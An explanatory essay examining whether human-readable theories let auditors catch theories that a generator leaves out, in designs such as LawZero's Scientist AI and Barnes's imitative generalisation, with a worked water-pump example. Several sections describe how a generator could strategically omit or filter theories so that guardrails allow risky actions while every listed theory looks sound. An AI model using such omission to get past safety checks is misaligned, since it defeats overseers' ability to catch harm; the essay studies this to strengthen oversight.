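# Whether human-readable theories reveal what a theory generator leaves out

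## How leaving out a theory changes a system's answer

Several explanations often fit the same evidence. A forecaster can answer from the best one alone or from all of them together, giving more weight to those the evidence supports better. Statisticians call the second method Bayesian model averaging. Some AI safety researchers want to base advanced AI on it. In their designs, a theory generator proposes candidate explanations of the data, and an estimator assigns probabilities to those explanations and to the answers that follow from them.

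Averaging over several theories is meant to make a system more cautious. A system that settles on one explanation may settle on a wrong one, under which a dangerous action looks harmless, while an average also takes rival explanations into account. But the average can include only theories that the theory generator has proposed. The generator can therefore shift the answer by leaving a theory out, even when every theory it does propose fits the evidence and is scored correctly. This influence is called the omission channel. Designs of this kind often require theories to be written in a format that a trained person can read, which may be natural language, logic, equations, code, or causal graphs (diagrams of what causes what). It is an open question whether this requirement closes the omission channel.

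### From theories to a prediction

The calculation starts with two numbers for each theory. The prior is the theory's probability before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood is the probability of seeing those data if the theory is true. Their product, divided by the sum of the same products over all theories, is the posterior, the theory's probability once the evidence counts:

posterior of T = (prior of T × likelihood of T) ÷ (sum of prior × likelihood over all theories)

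To predict an event, the system takes the event's probability under each theory, multiplies it by that theory's posterior, and adds up the results.

The main example of a system meant to work this way is the Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed as an alternative to AI agents that pursue goals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio now develops it at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal. In this design, a theory's prior probability halves with each extra bit needed to write it down, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable.

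The safety argument for averaging is based on a case in which two explanations fit the data equally well and one of them implies that a certain action is harmful. Ordinary training can leave a neural network fully confident in either explanation, since both fit, whereas averaging keeps some weight on the one that implies harm. The argument holds only if both explanations are already among those being considered.

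### The Scientist AI in its 2025 and 2026 forms

The 2025 design has two parts. The theory generator, called the world model, produces causal theories, which are sets of statements in natural or formal language with an account of which statements cause which. The estimator, called the inference machine, takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the answer's probability. Calculating that probability exactly would require a sum over all possible theories, which no computer can carry out, so Bengio and colleagues proposed to approximate it with neural networks. The world model learns to sample theories in proportion to prior times likelihood, and the inference machine learns largely from synthetic examples produced from those theories. A theory that the world model never samples contributes no such examples, so the omission carries over into the inference machine's estimates.

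*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the estimator into the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns a probability. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a 0.05 probability of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. The generator becomes the Explainer, a learned model that proposes a small set of unobserved statements worth considering for each query. The Predictor, not the Explainer, assigns probabilities to those statements. The system then draws truth values according to those probabilities and averages the predictions over many draws.

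The Predictor can also answer directly, without the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues liken the direct answer to fast intuition and the averaged answer to slow reasoning. Their example is a mathematical conjecture, where a good proof sketch can justify more confidence than an immediate guess.

This change alters the effect of leaving something out. In the 2025 scheme, omitting a theory removes its weight from the sum. In the 2026 scheme, the missing item is a statement, and omitting it would not change a perfectly consistent Predictor's answer, because the rules of probability give the same answer whichever statements one averages over. But a real Predictor is approximate, and the Explainer is there because direct estimates miss things that an explicit statement would bring out. Omissions can therefore affect the 2026 system's answer to the extent that its direct estimates miss such things.

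LawZero requires less of the generator than of the estimator. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue in *The Scientist AI* that only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, provided that the estimator judges them impartially. They compare this with proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful but untrusted prover. The comparison works well for bad theories, because the estimator can give them a low rating, but less well for missing ones. A claim stays unproved if the verifier receives no proof, but the estimator still returns a number when a theory is missing, and that number may be wrong.

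LawZero's *Research* page describes the Scientist AI as still under construction. For now, any judgment about how omitted theories affect its answers has to rest on argument and on evidence from other settings.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent that runs a town's water supply proposes to restart a pump after three unexplained drops in pressure. Three theories fit the data. Theory A is that the pressure sensor reads low in cold weather, theory B is that a valve upstream sticks half shut, and theory C is that the water main has a crack that widens under load. Harm here means a burst main. The chance that a restart causes one is 1% if A is true, 2% if B is true and 90% if C is true.

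Suppose also that C takes one bit more to write down than B and two bits more than A, so the priors of A, B and C are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. Multiplying each prior by that theory's likelihood gives the relative posterior probabilities.

| Theory | Relative prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior | Chance of harm | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cold sensor | 4 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 1% | 0.6% |
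| B: stuck valve | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2% | 0.5% |
| C: cracked main | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 90% | 13.5% |
| Total | | | 2.00 | 1.00 | | 14.6% |

The average chance of harm is 14.6%, and nearly all of it comes from the least probable theory. A guardrail is a check that blocks an action when the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 5%, it blocks the restart.

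If the generator never proposes C, the estimator divides by 1.70 instead of 2.00, so the posterior of A rises to about 0.71 and that of B to about 0.29. The average falls to about 1.3%, and the guardrail allows the restart.

An auditor who checks the shortened list finds nothing wrong with it. Both theories are plain sentences that fit the pressure record, their likelihoods are correct, and their odds against each other are still 12 to 5. Only the total by which the estimator divides has changed, and nobody knows what that total should be, because computing it would require summing over every possible theory. The omission also makes the forecast look more settled than it is. The remaining theories' predictions differ by one percentage point, whereas those of the full set ranged from 1% to 90%.

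The size of the shift equals the missing theory's posterior weight multiplied by the gap between its prediction and the average prediction of the rest. Here the shift is 0.15 × (90% − 1.3%), or 13.3 percentage points. Leaving out a theory that agrees with the others doesn't change the answer, however probable the theory is, and no omission can shift the answer by more than the missing theory's posterior weight. The main concern is an improbable theory with an extreme prediction. If A and B kept their proportions, leaving out C would change whether the restart goes ahead even if C's posterior were only a little over 4%.

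Other guardrail rules can fail in the same way. The flat threshold follows the 2025 design, but the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues defined in 2026 compares releasing an output with withholding it. It withholds the output if releasing it is predicted to raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds by a set factor. (The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) If the pump has a 1% chance of bursting when nobody restarts it, a restart raises the predicted odds of harm about seventeenfold under the full list and about 1.3-fold under the shortened list. A guardrail set to trip when the odds double would therefore block the restart under the full list and allow it under the shortened one.

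A worst-case rule does no better when C is left out. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues also considered blocking any action that would do harm under at least one plausible reading of a safety rule. Applied to theories, the same policy would stop the restart because of C alone, but without C the worst case on the list is 2%.

### Three kinds of omission

Theory C could be missing for quite different reasons.

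An omission is accidental when the generator misses a theory because its search, data or computation is limited. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to that of a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's mountains using only an altimeter. The altimeter shows the height where the person stands, and experience with other mountains suggests where to go next, but the person would have to visit every spot on the map to be sure of finding every mountain.

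One proposed partial remedy is to load the system with every theory that human scientists have already proposed. Similarly, the 2026 design requires the Explainer to include the truth of a person's claim among the statements it puts forward when a query involves that claim. Both safeguards cover only what people have already put into words. Neither would supply the hypothesis that this particular main is cracked if nobody had suggested it, even though engineers know a great deal about cracked pipes.

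Accidental omissions need not be random. Bengio and colleagues expect theories that require heavy computation to be assigned likelihoods that are too low, because an approximate network will fail to find the few configurations of data that those theories make probable. They give this as the reason a system with limited resources would rely on chemistry over quantum physics for large molecules. That preference is sensible for molecules, but it would be much less welcome if the theory requiring more computation were the one under which an action does harm.

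Strategic omission happens when the generator leaves out theories in a pattern that serves some outcome, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, the generator might drop the cracked-main theory at this waterworks and similar theories at fifty other plants, while still proposing alarming theories that wouldn't stop any agent from acting. Each omission would allow an agent to act, and none would look odd on its own.

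LawZero hopes to remove any motive for strategically leaving out theories by never rewarding the system in training for the consequences of its answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the 2026 paper, limits the safety case to hidden goals in the Predictor and excludes one-off honest mistakes. The safety case therefore does not cover accidental omissions, even though they can let through the same actions as strategic ones.

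A required format forces a system to leave out any theory the format cannot express. Bengio and colleagues assume that the system's language can express at least one correct causal model of the world, so the format cannot force the system to leave out every correct theory. They argue that the language can express every known scientific model because it includes natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length.

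The assumption is reasonable, but a working system cannot handle everything the language can express, because the Predictor accepts only queries of bounded length. The same paper also concedes that the network could hold beliefs that no statement expresses, which the Explainer could not reveal.

A theory can also be expressible without being readable. The 2025 design permits, as a last resort, a theory that consists of the numerical settings of a specialised machine-learning model. A person would learn very little from looking at ten million such numbers. A strict readability rule would exclude that theory, and loosening the rule to admit it would not help the reader understand it.

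The auditor at the waterworks sees the same two sentences about a sensor and a valve, whatever caused the generator to leave out a theory. If the search missed the theory, the generator needs more computation. If training biased the generator against the theory, it needs different training, and if its language can't express the theory, it needs a richer language. Someone who suspects a gap therefore has to find out why the theory is missing as well as what it is.

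### What a human-readable format requires

In the 2025 design, the readable form is a sparse causal model, in which each variable has a meaning in words and only a few direct causes. A user can ask for more detail on any step of an explanation. Bengio and colleagues expect some of this readability to arise without special effort, because a prior that favours short theories also favours the compact mechanisms that human scientists write down.

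Fornasiere and colleagues add that predictions must go through the readable causal model. The written theory is then supposed to produce the answer, not justify it afterwards. The 2025 paper accepts that the network's inference on a particular question often can't be fully interpreted, much as a physicist can predict how water will flow without being able to say how they did it.

All of these conditions apply to theories one at a time. A reader can check whether each theory has a definite meaning, whether it fits the pressure record, and whether its mechanism would lead to the stated risk. But completeness is a property of the whole list, so the list can still leave out a theory even if A and B are worded as clearly as possible.

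Clear wording may still indirectly help a reader notice a missing theory. An engineer who reads about a sensor and a valve may well ask about the pipe, whereas a column of network weights would not prompt that question. But the engineer may also find two sensible explanations and stop looking. The estimator could reserve some probability for unlisted theories, though someone would have to decide how much. It is still unsettled whether a person who understands every theory on the list can tell what is missing.

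## The view that readable theories let people catch omissions

The rules of Go fit on one page of code, but playing the game well takes a large neural network. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues used this contrast to argue that describing how something works is usually much simpler than answering questions about it. The same is true in physics, where the basic equations are short but predicting a molecule's properties from them takes computationally intensive simulations or large networks. If this pattern holds widely, people could read the theories behind an AI system's answers even when nobody could follow the calculation from theory to answer.

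Gaps in a short, readable theory can be easy to see. If someone deleted the rule about capturing stones from a page of Go rules, any player reading it would notice. The same player could not discover that a rule was missing by reading the weights of a Go-playing network. Optimists about readable formats think people can spot omissions in theories about the rest of the world as they would on the page of rules.

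LawZero's researchers defend readable theories mainly because they help people understand a system's answers. The argument that they also help people catch omissions draws on several of the researchers' proposals and on an older scheme called imitative generalisation, in which people judge written hypotheses themselves.

### Correcting a list by hand

At the waterworks, the generator proposed a cold sensor (theory A) and a stuck valve (theory B) but not a cracked main (theory C). The estimated chance of a burst was 1.3%, below the guardrail's 5% threshold.

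Suppose an engineer now reads the two theories beside a manual on pressure loss. The manual covers faulty instruments, valves and leaks, and nothing on the list is a leak. The engineer writes "the main has a crack that widens under load" in the same language as the other theories and submits it to the estimator, which works out its prior, its likelihood and the chance of a burst if it is true. The estimator can do this without summing over every possible theory, because it only has to compare the new theory's product of prior and likelihood with the products already on the list. If the listed products add up to S and the new theory's product is w, then

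new average = (S × old average + w × new theory's prediction) ÷ (S + w)

With S = 1.70, w = 0.30 and a prediction of 90%, the average rises from 1.3% to 14.6%, and the guardrail blocks the restart.

The 2026 design offers a shortcut, because its Predictor will assign a probability to any statement that isn't too long. Suppose the engineer asks it for three probabilities and gets 15% for a crack given the pressure record, 90% for a burst after a restart if there is a crack, and 1.3% if there isn't. The overall probability of a burst must then be 0.15 × 90% + 0.85 × 1.3%, or 14.6%. If the Predictor had given 1.3% for the overall probability, its outputs would be inconsistent, and the engineer could show this without already knowing the correct figure.

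This procedure is impossible with opaque theories. If A and B were two files of network weights, the engineer couldn't tell whether either already allowed for a crack, and so couldn't compare them with the manual. No one could write the missing theory as a file of weights either. The engineer could train another network on the pressure record, but wouldn't know whether the result was a new theory or a copy of A or B.

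Even with readable theories, the engineer's wording can affect the result, because each extra bit halves a theory's prior. If the engineer's sentence were three bits longer than the shortest statement of the same theory, w would fall to 0.0375 and the average to 3.2%. The guardrail would then allow the restart, even though the engineer had named the right danger. Three bits is less than half the storage for one letter of plain text, which takes eight. An engineer in a hurry writes less compactly than the trained generator, so the estimator would have to recognise a long and a short version as the same theory. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2026 that different programs can express the same causal model, and that the system must learn to recognise such equivalences because they can be subtle.

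The larger limitation is that scoring tests a suggestion only after someone has made it. The engineer, for example, thought of the crack because the manual had a chapter on leaks.

### Comparing the list with what people already know

Loading the system with every theory that scientists have already proposed would do some of the engineer's work in advance. The system would have to score each of those theories, so one it would otherwise have omitted would get a low score instead, which is an improvement because a person can dispute a score. An engineer who expects the likelihood of a cracked main to be about 0.3 can question the estimator's figure of 0.001, but has no figure to question if the theory never entered the system.

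Bengio and colleagues accept that loading would not guarantee finding better theories. They point out that human scientists face the same limit, because until someone finds a better theory, researchers may not know where to look for it or even that it exists. They are more hopeful about theories that the system has found but got slightly wrong. They suggest estimating the size of the error in those theories and making the guardrail stricter to match.

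A library of theories is more general than a list of explanations for one event. It may well contain the theory that mains crack under load, but someone still has to apply that theory to a particular main. In a network with 400 sections of pipe, the theory yields 400 explanations in which one section has cracked and 79,800 in which two have. A readable format lets a person who knows the network pick out the few sections worth considering and write them down.

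The 2026 design has a narrower rule that is easier to check. It stores most text as a record that somebody said something, and treats whether it is true as a separate question. The 2026 paper's example is the Flat Earth Society's statement that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The system would record that the society said this, and would treat the claim itself as a hypothesis, presumably with a negligible probability. When a query involves such a record, the Explainer must include the truth of the claim among the statements it proposes (Requirement 4.6).

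The rule is meant to train the system to estimate whether claims are true, when it might otherwise learn only to imitate the people who make them. It also helps an auditor check for omissions, because the system can return the Explainer's statements with its answer as a written trace. Suppose the query about the pump includes a logbook entry in which a night-shift operator wrote that the main under the bridge was cracked. The trace must then contain the statement that the main under the bridge is cracked. An auditor who knows nothing about hydraulics can look for each of the query's claims in the trace, and any claim without an entry is an omission.

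A reviewer could use the same rule to add a theory to the list, by writing in the query that a named engineer has said it. But an engineer's opinion is itself evidence, so the Predictor might raise the probability of a crack merely because an engineer mentioned one. Asking the Predictor directly about the crack avoids this problem.

If the operator had written only that the pressure had dropped again, Requirement 4.6 would not have obliged the Explainer to mention a crack. Attaching a chapter of the manual would add the general claim that cracks cause pressure loss, but not the claim that this main is cracked. The rule also depends on software that can recognise a claim in ordinary writing. Bengio and colleagues describe what that software must achieve but do not give a finished algorithm for it, and they expect it to make occasional errors.

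Auditors can also look for gaps across many traces. The 2026 argument assumes that facts about the world, as well as the claims people make, will be central to the best causal models. It suggests testing this by inspecting samples from the Explainer. If the samples explained people's statements almost entirely by other people's statements, an auditor who expected explanations based on facts about the world could see that they were missing.

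They suggest paraphrasing and translating statements to test whether the system understands what they mean. An auditor could adapt that test to look for omissions. If a cracked main appears in the trace when someone asks about the pump in French but not when they ask in English, the English trace has omitted it. The test can't reveal a theory that is missing from both traces.

The 2026 system's averaging can also expose some omissions. Suppose the Explainer proposes only the sensor and the valve, and the Predictor gives them probabilities of 60% and 25%. If the two faults never occur together, both statements are false in about 15% of the system's draws. If the predicted chance of a burst jumps to 90% in those draws, a reader can tell that some unnamed cause accounts for nearly all the risk. This requires the Predictor's probabilities to reflect the crack already, without help from the Explainer.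 If the Predictor instead gave the sensor 71% and the valve 29%, there would be no such draws to examine.

### People as judges of written hypotheses

People play a larger part in the scheme described in Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). Barnes simplified an idea that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano outlined in 2020 as "learning the prior". Both were trying to solve a supervision problem. A model may learn things from a huge dataset that no person has time to learn, and people can't judge the model's plans properly without access to that knowledge.

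Barnes's example is a set of labelled dog photographs in which every husky stands on snow. Two rules fit the photographs equally well. One labels any large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf as a husky, and the other labels any picture with a lot of white in its lower half as a husky. The rules give different answers for a husky on grass. There is no strong reason for a neural network to learn the sensible rule, but a person has a strong reason to choose it, even if they have never learned to recognise a husky.

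Imitative generalisation puts that preference to use. A search program proposes written instructions for labelling the photographs. People judge how plausible the instructions are, and how probable each known label is if the instructions are correct. Neural networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, which lets the search try far more instructions than people could read. Each set of instructions, z, receives a score:

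score of z = log prior of z + sum of the log-likelihoods of the known labels

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the score ranks instructions by prior times likelihood, as in Bayesian averaging, except that both numbers come from human judgement. People then use the highest-scoring instructions to label new photographs, including those of huskies on grass, and a final network learns to imitate their labels. People find it hard to state a probability for a page of instructions, so Barnes suggests asking them to compare two candidates at a time.

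People can use their judgement to reject the snow rule, a bad hypothesis that the search proposed, but if the search never proposed the wolf-like dog, they would have nothing better to choose. They might still realise that something was wrong, because a list with only the snow rule looks absurd. At the waterworks they would get no such warning, since a cold sensor and a stuck valve are both sensible explanations.

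Other parts of the scheme deal with omissions more directly. Because searching through long texts is difficult, Barnes suggests having the people who label the photographs write their own hypotheses about each breed, then training a model to imitate how they do it. This generator would tend to propose what people would propose, but much faster, which should prevent many obvious omissions. It would probably also miss what the labellers tend to miss.

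The written hypothesis can also describe a range of possibilities with a probability for each. For the pump, it might read "71% sensor, 29% valve". An engineer judges this list as a whole and can mark it down for leaving no room for a leak, whereas in the Scientist AI no score applies to the whole list. If this part of imitative generalisation worked, it would be the best version of the optimistic view, because completeness would affect which list the system uses, although the engineer would still have to think of leaks.

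Barnes also considers hypotheses that consist of a neural network with written labels on its parts, and here a reader can notice something missing. A network whose "husky detector" actually detects snow could do just as well on the training photographs as one that detects huskies. But a person who traced the connections might see that a high snow reading was enough to produce the answer "husky", with no contribution from ears, tail or coat, and reject the label as implausible. People can do this because they know what features a dog has, and what they find is a missing part of a hypothesis they already have. Noticing that an entire hypothesis is absent is harder, because no diagram shows the gap.

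Barnes acknowledges several obstacles, including doubts about whether text can convey some kinds of knowledge at all. Length is the most important obstacle to detecting omissions. A text that captured everything a large model had learned might take a person impractically long to read, and confirming that it didn't cover cracked mains would mean searching all of it. Barnes hopes that AI assistants could read the text and pull out the relevant parts, but says they would have to be aligned, meaning that they reliably do what their users intend. An assistant would also choose what to leave out, which would create another omission channel between the text and the reader.

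Barnes calls imitative generalisation more of a research proposal than an algorithm. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later commentary, describes Christiano's original outline as very high-level and calls it an understatement to say that some details remained to be worked out.

### Questioning and auditing what is on the list

LawZero's proposals also let people examine the theories they are shown. In the 2025 design, a person or another AI can question any part of an explanation, much as scientists do when they review each other's work.

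At the waterworks, an engineer could ask why the valve would stick, how far it would have to close to produce the observed drops, and whether the timing fits. Such questions can show that a theory is wrong or that it omits a cause. If the theory makes pressure depend on the valve and on demand, for example, the engineer may ask why it leaves out the condition of the pipe. The omission may be harmless, since favoring short theories means leaving out minor causes.

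Asking what else could explain the drops is different, because the question goes back to the generator that left out the crack. Asking repeatedly can help if the generator missed the crack by chance. If the 2025 world model has learned to sample the cracked main at its proper rate of 15%, ten samples will miss it about one time in five, and thirty samples will miss it less than one time in a hundred. No number of samples will produce the crack if the model has never learned to propose it.

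The 2025 design also requires the statements in an explanation to be consistent with one another, as measured by their joint probability. The 2026 version adds that training penalises an explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion. Bengio and colleagues infer that a chain of reasoning can't be plausible at every step and still reach a harmful false conclusion without being penalised in training. These requirements are a real obstacle to a system that wants to justify a false answer with a bad argument. They do less to prevent the omission at the waterworks, where each theory fits the record and supports its own low estimate of the risk.

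Their most ambitious claim about readable traces is that they could reveal hidden agents. If the model can put into words knowledge that points to an agent secretly steering events, then an explanation that mentions the agent should appear in the Explainer's samples, where an auditor can read it. They also expect that if a malicious agent became the leading explanation of the data, people could discover this by asking the Predictor how it explains the data. In both cases, the auditor finds the agent because it appears in a trace.

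They accept that a harmful process in the network's weights might produce coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They argue that such a process would have to either show up in the explanations or maintain a coordinated pattern of wrong predictions. Readers can help only in the first case. For the second, the authors argue that training is very unlikely to produce such a pattern, and LawZero describes the safety case as a whole as resting on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

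The more reliably the Explainer mentions real dangers, the more a trace without a warning should reassure an auditor. Suppose the Explainer never mentions a crack that isn't there. If it mentions 95% of real cracks, a trace with no mention of one lowers the odds of a crack by 95%. If it mentions only 5% of them, the odds fall by only 5%. Measuring that rate requires a working system, and until LawZero has one, an auditor can't tell which case applies.

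## The view that readers cannot see what is absent

Suppose a second town has the same pump and pressure record as the first, but a new main that nobody has reason to think is cracked. A generator that searched thoroughly there would list two theories, a cold sensor and a stuck valve. In the first town, a generator that found the cracked main but left it out would list the same two theories in the same words. Any test that uses only the list must give the same result for both generators. Translating the theories into logic or drawing them as causal graphs would not help, because the results would be identical too.

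Readers may still be able to detect an omission, but only with evidence from outside the list. The engineer with the manual had such evidence. Other readers may know how thoroughly the generator searched, or what a full report should cover. People who doubt that readable formats expose omissions argue that readers often lack this outside knowledge, or have no good reason to trust it.

### Theories that scientists failed to think of

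Trained readers have overlooked theories even when nobody was hiding anything. Charles Darwin explained inheritance by a theory called pangenesis, in which every part of a parent's body produces buds and the offspring grows from them. A child's nose would then resemble its parent's because buds from the parent's nose helped to form it. Biologists now explain the resemblance by a common cause. The eggs from which the parent and child grew contained some of the same hereditary material, which shaped both noses. This explanation takes only a sentence or two to write down, but Darwin never considered it in his defence of pangenesis.

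In *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists are in this position again and again. The evidence they have supports theories they have not thought of just as well as it supports the theories they accept. Stanford's book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) developed the argument, and *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* works through the Darwin case. Drawing on the reconstructions by Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record*, and by Marshall (2021), in *Stanford*, one can set it out in four steps:

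1. Ruling out every theory but one is a reliable method only for people who have considered all the plausible theories.
2. Past scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted the evidence of their day and that later scientists accepted.
3. Present scientists are probably no better at thinking of every plausible theory.
4. So nobody should believe a present theory merely because it has outlasted the rivals that people thought of.

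Philosophers call the method in step 1 eliminative inference. Marshall's handout traces the worry about it to the physicist Pierre Duhem. He discussed two hypotheses, that light is a swarm of projectiles and that it is a wave in some medium, and asked whether anyone could declare that one of them must be true. An engineer who rules out the stuck valve and blames the sensor is also considering only two explanations.

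Stanford's other main cases also come from the study of heredity. Francis Galton did not consider that the effect of one hereditary unit might depend on the units around it. August Weismann did not think of a way for specialised cells to carry complete copies of an organism's hereditary information.

As Ruhmkorff recounts in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2011), Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that these cases, the failures of three people over about 25 years, do not show that science as a whole fails. Other scientists soon supplied what the three had missed, and today's scientific community is far larger. This is a good reply for theories that thousands of researchers can examine for decades, but it is less help to an engineer who has an afternoon to decide whether to restart a pump.

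Ruhmkorff also objects that even if individuals are unlikely to think of a plausible rival theory when one exists, that doesn't make it likely that one exists, any more than people's failure to notice tigers makes it likely that there are tigers nearby. Stanford's sample is also biased, Ruhmkorff argues, because it consists of successive theories about the same phenomena, and at most one of those can be true by today's standards. History would look the same if each field had only a few plausible theories and scientists were slow to find them. In that case past failures would be encouraging, since each would leave fewer theories to discover.

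Ruhmkorff's objection succeeds against Stanford's claim that today's best theories probably have unknown rivals. But it does not undermine the evidence from Stanford's cases that individuals often fail to notice a missing theory. That evidence matters here because the hope for readable formats is that someone reading a generator's list will notice what is missing.

Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, also report Juha Saatsi's complaint that Stanford's argument mostly reuses older ones, including the inference that present theories are probably false because past ones were. Magnus, answering a similar charge, points out that the older inference generalises about theories, whereas Stanford's generalises about scientists. A better theory therefore does not answer Stanford's argument unless the people judging that theory have also become better at thinking of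 alternatives.

Magnus limits Stanford's argument to cases where people rely on elimination and have no good reason to think that they have covered the serious possibilities. If one of five people in a secluded manor must have committed a murder, and the evidence clears four, it is reasonable to blame the fifth. The waterworks case is fairly similar, because engineers have been repairing pipes for a long time and know most of the ways they fail. The argument is stronger where an AI system proposes mechanisms in a field that people barely understand, which is also where they would most want its help.

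Magnus also points out that which theories count as serious depends on what people already believe. In 1785, every object that physicists had observed moved so slowly that the effects of special relativity were negligible. If someone had proposed the theory then, physicists could reasonably have dismissed it as a fantasy. A list can therefore contain every theory that its readers would take seriously and still lack the true one.

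Readers can't rely on a feeling of completeness either. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* points out that the scientists in Stanford's cases were often reasonably sure they had considered every plausible theory, and were wrong. Better evidence, according to the paper, might include a long period in which theories stayed stable despite vigorous attempts to replace them, together with signs that scientists would have found a rival if one existed, such as funding for unpopular views. Most of this evidence is about how people searched, and none of it appears in the wording of the theories.

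### What an unsuccessful search shows

String theory makes its characteristic predictions at energies far beyond any present experiment, but some physicists trust it partly because long efforts have produced no good alternative. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) proved in *The No Alternatives Argument* that, under fairly weak assumptions, failure to find a good alternative is evidence for a theory.

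They connect the failed search to the theory through an unknown number, Y, of alternatives that also fit the data and meet the same theoretical requirements. If Y is small, a search is more likely to come back empty. If Y is small, the theory that scientists already have is also more likely to be adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations, because there were fewer wrong theories for them to settle on. An empty search therefore makes a small Y more probable, which in turn makes the theory more probable. With T for "the theory is adequate" and F for "nobody has found an alternative", the result is

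P(T given F) > P(T)

The proof assumes that the failed search bears on the theory only through the number of alternatives, Y, and that the difficulty of the search, D, is independent of Y. It also assumes that extra alternatives never make an empty search or an adequate theory more likely, and that for at least part of the range of Y, fewer alternatives make both outcomes strictly more likely. The result holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, provided they aren't certain of it.

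D covers everything else that affects whether a search succeeds, including the searchers' skill, their computers and how hard the problem is. A search that finds nothing is also evidence that D is high. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that it may support "this problem is too hard for us" more strongly than it supports the theory. The argument gives the theory much support only if there are independent reasons to think that the search would have succeeded had there been something to find.

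A generator that drops theories belongs in the same place as a hard problem, because it too produces empty searches when alternatives exist. Suppose the engineer thinks there is an even chance that some serious rival to the listed theories exists. If there is none, the list contains the right explanation with probability 90%, and if there is one, with probability 30%. Before the search, then, the probability that the list contains the right explanation is 60%. An honest search finds an existing rival 80% of the time. When the search comes back empty, the probability that there is no rival is

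0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.83

and the probability that the list contains the right explanation rises to 0.83 × 90% + 0.17 × 30%, or 80%.

If the engineer assigns a probability of q to the generator having a filter that removes every rival it finds, the chance of an empty result when a rival exists rises from 0.2 to q + (1 − q) × 0.2.

| Probability of a filter | Chance of an empty result if a rival exists | Probability of no rival after an empty result | Probability that the list contains the right explanation |
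|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 83% | 80% |
| 10% | 28% | 78% | 77% |
| 50% | 60% | 63% | 68% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 60% |

A small suspicion that there is a filter only slightly weakens the evidence from an empty result. If the engineer is certain that there is a filter, an empty result provides no evidence and the probability stays at 60%. At intermediate levels of suspicion, an empty result supports both the listed theories and the suspicion. For example, it raises the probability of a filter from 50% to about 63%.

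Better search helps much less when the reader suspects a filter, because the filter might remove the extra theories before the reader sees them. A generator that found every existing rival would raise the last figure to 90% if the engineer could rule out a filter, but only to 70% if the engineer thought a filter was as likely as not.

This weakness is less serious in science, because many groups look for alternatives and compete to publish them. An alternative would stay hidden only if a filter operated in every group, whereas one filter is enough when there is a single generator.

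A selective filter can also make the search look more thorough than it was. Suppose the generator lists eight unlikely but harmless faults and leaves out the crack. The engineer may reasonably conclude that it searched thoroughly, and so find the crack's absence from the list more reassuring. Dawid and colleagues suggest using the record of similar theories in the same research programme to estimate how many alternatives a theory has. An engineer could likewise check how often a generator's past lists contained the right explanation. But a filter that operated only on rare, high-stakes questions would barely affect that record.

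### Treating silence as bad news

Economists who study sellers and buyers are more hopeful that people can infer what is left out. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may say as much or as little as he likes, but may not lie. If he says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said there were at least three. If he says there are at least six, buyers can conclude that there are exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so he reveals the number.

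The same reasoning applies to the waterworks if a person with an interest in the outcome replaces the generator. A contractor wants to run the main at high pressure, and the town permits more pressure when it thinks a burst is less likely. Everyone knows that the main must be either sound, worn or cracked. The contractor has inspected it and can show the town either a genuine inspection report or nothing.

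| State of the main | Probability beforehand | Chance of a burst |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 1% |
| Worn | 17% | 2% |
| Cracked | 3% | 90% |

Suppose the town assumed that a silent contractor's main had the average chance of a burst, 3.8%. A contractor with a sound main would then show the report, to lower the town's estimate to 1%. That would leave only contractors with worn or cracked mains silent, and the average risk for those two groups is 15.2%. A contractor with a worn main would therefore also show the report, to lower the estimate to 2%. Only a contractor with a cracked main would still have a reason to stay silent, so the town should take silence to mean a 90% risk. Economists call this process unravelling.

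Milgrom (1981) proved a general version in *Good News and Bad News*. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. If the buyer can detect concealment, then in every equilibrium of the kind Milgrom considers, the salesman withholds nothing that matters to the purchase. The buyer is extremely sceptical, assuming that whatever the salesman withholds is as unfavourable as it could be.

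This is a better defence of readable formats than hoping that readers will notice a gap. Unravelling requires statements that the other side can check, and a theory in plain language or logic is much easier to check than a file of network weights. The reader only has to notice that the report on the main is missing, not work out what is wrong with the main. A guardrail could treat every missing report as bad news, whether the generator's omission was strategic or accidental, although accidental omissions would then cause false alarms.

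However, readers must be able to check a disclosure easily. Grossman's example of a costly disclosure is a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, which a patient would need four years of medical training to understand. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) gives a fairly mild condition under which full disclosure remains possible, which is that disclosing never costs more than the value implied by the worst information. A readable format makes disclosure easier, but less so for theories that are hard to put into words.

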